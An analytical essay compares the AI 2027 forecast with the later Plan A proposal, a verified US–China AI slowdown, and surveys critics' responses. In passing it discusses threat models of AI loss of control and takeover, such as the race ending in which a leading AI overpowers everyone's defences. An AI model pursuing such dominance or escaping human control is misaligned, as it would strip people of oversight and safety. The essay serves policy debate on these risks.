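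It starts much like AI 2027. Companies are racing, and without intervention they would build superintelligence in 2030. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, which leaves the race unchanged, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The candidates debate options that the authors set out in a flowchart, ranging from Plan D, in which America keeps racing, to Plan S, a much longer halt. The story doesn't specify who wins, but the winner adopts Plan A, a deal with China.

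Alexander explains the deal on Astral Codex Ten. Neither country trusts the other, so each must gain from the agreement even if the other tries to cheat. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the two governments can order them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. The governments trace existing chips through sales records, which the team estimates would find 98.5% of them. All these chips then go to licensed datacenters, which each side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop.

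The plan doesn't delay superintelligence forever, partly because of the missing 1.5% of chips. The team calculates that a country secretly using so few chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Treaties also collapse, and Alexander cites the Iran nuclear deal and the American–Russian arms treaties. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, until dangerous AIs no longer need giant datacenters that inspectors can find. So the two governments use the time to raise a shared ceiling on AI capability in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as good as the best human experts, keep them in heavily guarded datacenters, and have them work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040, but Alexander says that the date is for the sake of the story, and that he would give the AIs until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

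Rodriguez and Cox list four principles behind the plan: buy time, make research public, spread AI across many companies and countries, and keep progress reversible. The last principle addresses a risk created by delay. Both countries would keep building chips during the agreement, so if it broke down they could race much faster than before. The plan therefore lets each side destroy the other's new datacenters. One suggestion is to put America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war. On openness, Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights", which would let outsiders "check the AI company's homework" (*First look*, 2026).

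These measures are nearly the reverse of those in the slowdown ending, where one American company holds half the world's AI computing power, a small committee controls it, America launches cyberattacks on China's research, and the delay lasts about four months. In Plan A, several companies in different countries advance together for about a decade, with their research in public view. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he considers concentration of power the second-greatest danger of superintelligence, after loss of control. If AI 2027 persuaded a White House official to centralise computing power, it would have led him towards an outcome its lead author fears.

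### Comparing the two scenarios

| | AI 2027 | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Predictive accuracy | To recommend a course of action |
| Order of reasoning | From the present, one likely step at a time | From a list of dangers to the decisions that might avoid them |
| Likelihood | The most likely path when the authors wrote it, though the exact story is very improbable | 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it |
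| Request to the reader | Debate it, bet against it or write a rival | Adopt it or propose something better |
| Support | Five research supplements, war games and more than 100 reviewers | More than a dozen supplements, mostly on how to carry out the plan |
| Date of superintelligence | December 2027 or April 2028 | 2040, delayed from 2030 |

Plan A closely resembles AI 2027. Each is a story with dated events and supporting research, and most of the authors are the same. Plan A also depends heavily on forecasts, such as how China would respond to an offer, how fast the economy would grow and how long a cheat would need to catch up. The team tried to make everyone outside the American government behave believably, but Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend that they do".

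That assumption would be a real difference even if neither scenario had a label. AI 2027 asked what the government would probably do, and Plan A asked what it should do. The writers' odds reflect this. They thought the race ending was the most likely course of events from the point at which they wrote it, but they give Plan A at most a one-in-five chance. Calling Plan A a prediction would contradict those odds, and nobody could sincerely recommend the race ending.

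The labels "forecast" and "advocacy" are least helpful for the slowdown ending, which the authors neither expected nor wanted. In both that ending and Plan A, they fixed one thing in advance and tried to keep the rest realistic. For the slowdown ending they fixed the result, that humans stay in control, while for Plan A they fixed the government's decisions and worked out what would follow, which is closer to what an adviser needs.

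Plan A still has the problem that critics found with AI 2027's story form, because readers see one detailed future in which the plan works. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan, and compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Someone who reads only the story will learn about the cured diseases and the citizen's dividend, an annual payment to everyone, which reaches $1.6 million a person in 2035. That reader can tell from the word "recommendation" that the authors want this future, but not how likely the plan is to fail.

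### Whether AI 2027 was the first half of a campaign

Plan A gives readers who suspect that AI 2027 is advocacy a new reason to think so. The team published a terrifying account of what would happen if nobody acted, and fifteen months later published a way out. Kokotajlo used AI 2027 to argue for Plan A when he spoke to Lawfare. He said that people who expect to muddle through should say what that would look like, suggested that it might look like AI 2027, and pointed out that AI 2027 "doesn't end very well". Larsen told Axios that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo". The announcement of Plan A describes the organisation's mission as helping to make AGI go well, and lists forecasting and planning as two things it has tried.

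The team always expected the forecast to lead to policy advice and was open about it. A box in AI 2027 promised policy recommendations, and the team had told donors that it might write a policy playbook. But recommending a policy after making a forecast doesn't show that the forecast was invented to justify the policy. The charge of advocacy has substance only if the team shaped the forecast to fit the plan.

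The details count against the idea that AI 2027 was written to promote Plan A. The team worked out much of Plan A after AI 2027, including the crash programme on verification, so they can't have written the plot to fit a detailed plan. The government measures in AI 2027's good ending also conflict with those in Plan A. And AI 2027 has diplomats discuss almost exactly the kind of verified agreement that Plan A requires and then fail because neither government wants to be seen as giving in, which opponents of Plan A could quote. Someone writing the scenario to promote Plan A would have used the good ending to make a deal with China look achievable.

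The choice of 2030 as the default date for superintelligence also fits badly with a campaign based on fear. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 2030 was a little later than his own estimate, though it was Larsen's median. They chose it partly so that their scenarios would cover different years.

The team's hopes may still have affected their predictions. People who expect to recommend slowing down may find it easier to imagine races that end badly. Plan A doesn't show whether that happened in 2025, but it makes the team's preferences clearer, so readers can now check AI 2027 for signs that those preferences influenced the forecast.

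### How people received Plan A

Much of the criticism was about politics. A reader who admired the detail of Plan A commented under the team's announcement that the plan assumed American leaders would have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. In that view, AI policy is inseparable from the contest with China, but the reader thought politicians saw them as two different subjects. The reader also asked why the government in the story doesn't take over the AI companies, arguing that the Defense Production Act gives it legal tools, the companies are unpopular, and a candidate who promised a takeover would appeal to voters more than rivals with more complicated ideas.

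This is a good objection to a plan that depends on a president choosing one option from a flowchart. AI 2027 itself had included something close to that takeover. The team forecast it as something a frightened government might do, but left it out of their recommendations. A realistic campaign for Plan A would have to explain how to keep such a takeover from displacing the plan.

On Astral Codex Ten, a reader called Plan A "a work of fantasy" and drew the same contrast as the team, describing AI 2027 as a forecast and Plan A as a wish-list. The reader thought only a right-wing president with firm support from his own side and some trust from the left could make such a deal, as Nixon did when he opened relations with China, and doubted that anyone like that would appear within three or four years. In *ai 2040 plan a thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter wondered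 who the document was for. The commenter wrote that policymakers neither know nor care what "acausal trade" (cooperation between parties who can't communicate) is, and that much of the text seemed too strange to persuade them.

Kokotajlo concedes part of this. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", he told Axios, even if the audience probably won't listen. Alexander's more practical defence is that Plan A gives voters a minimum standard for judging other proposals, even if no government ever adopts it. When a politician proposes banning datacenters or retraining workers, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is as good as Plan A. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, praised the team for inviting scrutiny and said he would assign Plan A to his law students and have them test their own proposals in the same way.

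The warmest praise in the LessWrong comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement came from someone who had spent months working on Plan A at Lightcone, which runs the forum. Even this contributor said they had seen better plans, but that Plan A was the best anyone had written up in such detail. They thought its main value lay in the many questions the team had to confront while working it out.

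Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret one important part of Plan A, which is that almost nothing significant happens until America and China reach an agreement. He said that a government that had already regulated its own companies would be more likely to get China to join, and that voters want domestic rules whatever China does. He was encouraged that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. The petition came after Plan A, but he didn't claim that Plan A had caused it.

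The regret shows a limit of scenario scrutiny. The team had spent about a year writing out the consequences step by step, and still put the steps in what Kokotajlo now thinks is the wrong order. The method helped the team notice a missing technology but not a questionable judgement about politics, the area where AI 2027 had the least research behind it.

### When the forecast decides the policy

Some of the sharpest disagreements about Plan A come from different forecasts. One LessWrong commenter thought it left out the most useful measure, a ban on sharing new ideas about how to build AI. The commenter feared that somebody would publish a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and then controlling large datacenters wouldn't help. The commenter wanted AI research restricted to people with security clearances, as nuclear weapons research is.

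A defender of Plan A replied that such a discovery was unlikely because most progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. A member of the team added that Plan A already includes significant attempts to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Openness is sensible if algorithms can't advance far without many chips, but it could be fatal if they can. The commenter put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control at 98% if the companies carried on roughly as they were. Someone who believes that will think almost any restriction is justified. The team replied that they had included Plan S, the longer halt, because they considered it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

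Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favoured a different policy because he questioned another assumption. In a July 2025 response to AI 2027, he pointed out that the leading AI in the race ending becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences change little. He thought this was hard to reconcile with such fast progress in biology and medicine. People in that world could also have cleaner indoor air, quick detection of new diseases and much more secure software, and could use their own AIs to resist manipulation.

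If the leading AI can defeat everyone else, it is very important that a careful project builds it first, and giving that project its rivals' chips starts to make sense. If defences can keep up, Buterin argued, a single dominant project is less necessary and more dangerous, and governments should help defensive technology to spread. He still wanted AI to develop more slowly, to give defenders more time to prepare. His disagreement with a forecast about biological weapons and computer security therefore undermines the case for centralisation but not the case for slowing down.

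In late 2025, members of the AI 2027 team wrote a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they are wary of drastic policies based on speculative risks. Despite this large disagreement, both groups supported transparency and auditing, and wanted governments to become better at tracking what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that AI capable of replacing people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, that it might not arrive this decade, that nobody has solved alignment, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

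They could agree on these measures without agreeing on the future because precautions that do little harm are worth taking even against unlikely dangers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reporting rules would do society 1 unit of harm either way and prevent 50 units if an intelligence explosion were coming. The rules are worth having if the chance of one is above 2%. If an international deal to hold AI back would do 30 units of harm and prevent 100, it is worth making only if the chance is above 30%. Somebody who puts the chance at 5% and somebody who puts it at 60% should both support the reporting rules, but only the second should support the deal.

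Plan A is in the second category, so it depends on the forecast much more than the joint statement does. Alexander's argument that the delay would sacrifice little also depends on the forecast. He says that even the slow world of Plan A would have economic growth in double and then triple digits and would cure cancer by 2035, so people who want rapid progress should be content with it. This holds only if AI at the level of the best human experts is possible by the mid-2030s and can transform the economy that quickly. He writes that if AI turns out to bring a few useful inventions in the 2040s, "then I'm wrong about everything".
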